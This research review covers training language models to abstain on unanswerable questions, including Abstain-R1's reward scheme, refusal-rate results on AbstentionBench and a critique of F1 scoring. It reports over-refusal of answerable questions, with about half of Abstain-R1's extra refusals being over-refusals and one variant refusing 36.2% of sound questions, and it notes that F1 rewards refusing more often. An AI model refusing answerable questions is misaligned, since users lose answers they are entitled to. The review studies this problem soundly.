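*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on that recognition. If so, training needs to connect that existing signal to the decision to refuse, which is easier than creating the signal.

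### Adding unanswerable questions to training

Song and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for refusing them. This restored much of the model's lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit extended to other maths problems and to factual questions.

Liang and colleagues developed the idea further in Abstain-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked responses to questions from AbstentionBench, then used GRPO on Song and colleagues' maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. One unanswerable problem defines a number x by an equation and asks for x² + y, without ever defining y. The rewards, apart from one for correct formatting, are

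- for an answerable question: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing
- for an unanswerable question: 1 for refusing and identifying what is missing, 0.3 for refusing without doing so, and 0 for answering

On an answerable question, refusing earns less than a wrong answer. The reward therefore teaches the model to recognise flawed questions and discourages it from admitting ignorance. Suppose the model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability u, and that it would answer correctly with probability p if the question is sound. If it can also say what is missing, refusing pays better when

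u > (1 + p)/(2 + p)

A model that is sure it could answer a sound version of the question should refuse only if it thinks the chance that the question is unsound is above 67%. The threshold drops to 50% for a model that has no idea how to answer. Not knowing how to answer therefore makes refusal a little more attractive, but a model that is certain the question is sound should always guess.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on Abstain-Test, which comes from the same sources as the training data, and on Abstain-QA and SelfAware, which were not used in training. The table shows how often each model refused.

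| Model | Abstain-Test: answerable / unanswerable (%) | Abstain-QA: answerable / unanswerable (%) | SelfAware: unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before this training | 18.8 / 9.4 | 15.3 / 30.0 | 82.3 |
| Abstain-R1 | 20.4 / 68.1 | 16.8 / 40.1 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 / 58.4 | 4.3 / 31.2 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 / 52.2 | 0.2 / 9.1 | 63.8 |

On Abstain-Test, the untrained model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Training raised the gap in refusal rates (unanswerable minus answerable) from −9.4 points to +47.7. On Abstain-QA, the gap grew only from 14.7 to 23.3 points. The skill carried over, since refusals rose much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but the improvement was less than a sixth of that on familiar material. The SelfAware results can't show whether the skill carried over, because Liang and colleagues report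 refusals only for its unanswerable questions, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

A version of Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, fewer than the untrained model did, which agrees with Song and colleagues' finding. But it got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, against 57.2% for Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 refused 19.9 points more of the answerable questions, so it gave 10.3 points fewer right answers and 9.6 points fewer wrong ones. On net, about half of the extra refusals were over-refusals. Abstain-R1 had learned to refuse unanswerable questions without becoming good at refusing answerable ones it didn't know, as one would expect from its reward.

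Without the −1 penalty for refusing an answerable question, the model balanced answering and refusing less well. It refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

A prompt achieved much of this without training. When Liang and colleagues showed the original Qwen model five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, it refused 59.2% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test and 23.2% of the answerable ones. The starting figure of 9.4% was therefore low partly because the model hadn't been shown what response the test expected. Abstain-R1 still refused more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones, and it was more accurate.

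### From unknown questions to unanswerable ones

Arora and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction. GracefulRL trains a model on maths problems that all have answers and rewards it for refusing those it can't solve. In its written reasoning, the trained Qwen3-4B model treated problems as unknown and refused them because a calculation had become too complex or it couldn't recall a suitable theorem. Arora and colleagues then gave it 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable.

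They scored it by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses (recall) with the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 over the 20 datasets rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious prompt to 0.68 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version, scored 0.59. Arora and colleagues describe this as a hint of generalisation beyond maths.

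The rise in F1 from 0.47 to 0.68 is less impressive than it looks, because F1 rewards frequent refusal. A program that refuses prompts at random has a precision of 0.447 whatever its refusal rate. Its F1 is about 0.47 if it refuses half of the prompts and about 0.62 if it refuses all of them. A model could therefore make most of the gain by refusing more often, without any ability to tell which questions it should refuse. Only the last 0.06 is more than constant refusal could achieve, and that figure is approximate because these calculations pool all the prompts, while Arora and colleagues average over datasets. The chat model's F1 of 0.59 is below the score for constant refusal.

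The comparison with the chat model has another problem. GracefulRL's prompts offered "I don't know" as a response, and a program counted only that exact phrase, while a language model judged the chat model's replies under the benchmark's broader definition. But the test is also partly unfair to GracefulRL, because its training encourages it to refuse answerable problems that are too hard for it, and AbstentionBench counts those refusals as mistakes. Separate refusal rates for unanswerable questions, answerable ones the model can solve and answerable ones it can't would be much more informative than F1.

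Results from Arora and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues suggest that recognising a flawed question and recognising one's own ignorance are partly separate skills. To teach both, a developer should reward refusal during training on flawed questions and on sound questions the model can't answer.

### New settings

There is much less evidence about new settings. TriviaQA was a new setting for Damani and colleagues' model, which had trained with paragraphs in the prompt and now had to answer from memory. Its stated confidence remained reliable there, but less so on SimpleQA, which also requires memory but asks about more obscure facts. The difficulty of the questions seems to have mattered more than the absence of paragraphs.

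Moving to long answers changes the task, because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" in place of a short answer hasn't practised leaving one doubtful sentence out of a biography. Wu and colleagues obtained confidence values for single steps of a maths solution, but those values don't test this kind of transfer because their model practised stating them throughout training.

Tools add another difficulty because an agent must decide whether to search again, stop or ask the user before it has an answer to judge. AWA-RL and BAPO train search agents to make these decisions. This shows that a reward can teach search agents to refuse, but not that refusal learned on plain questions would carry over to them. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear how well Abstain-R1's behaviour would transfer to open-ended tasks, other languages or work with tools. Arora and colleagues did not test coding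 agents or long tasks, and note that the right fallback may differ greatly between domains. For a maths problem, a short reply is enough, but an agent halfway through changing a database may need to restore the earlier state, which a model can't learn to do from question answering.
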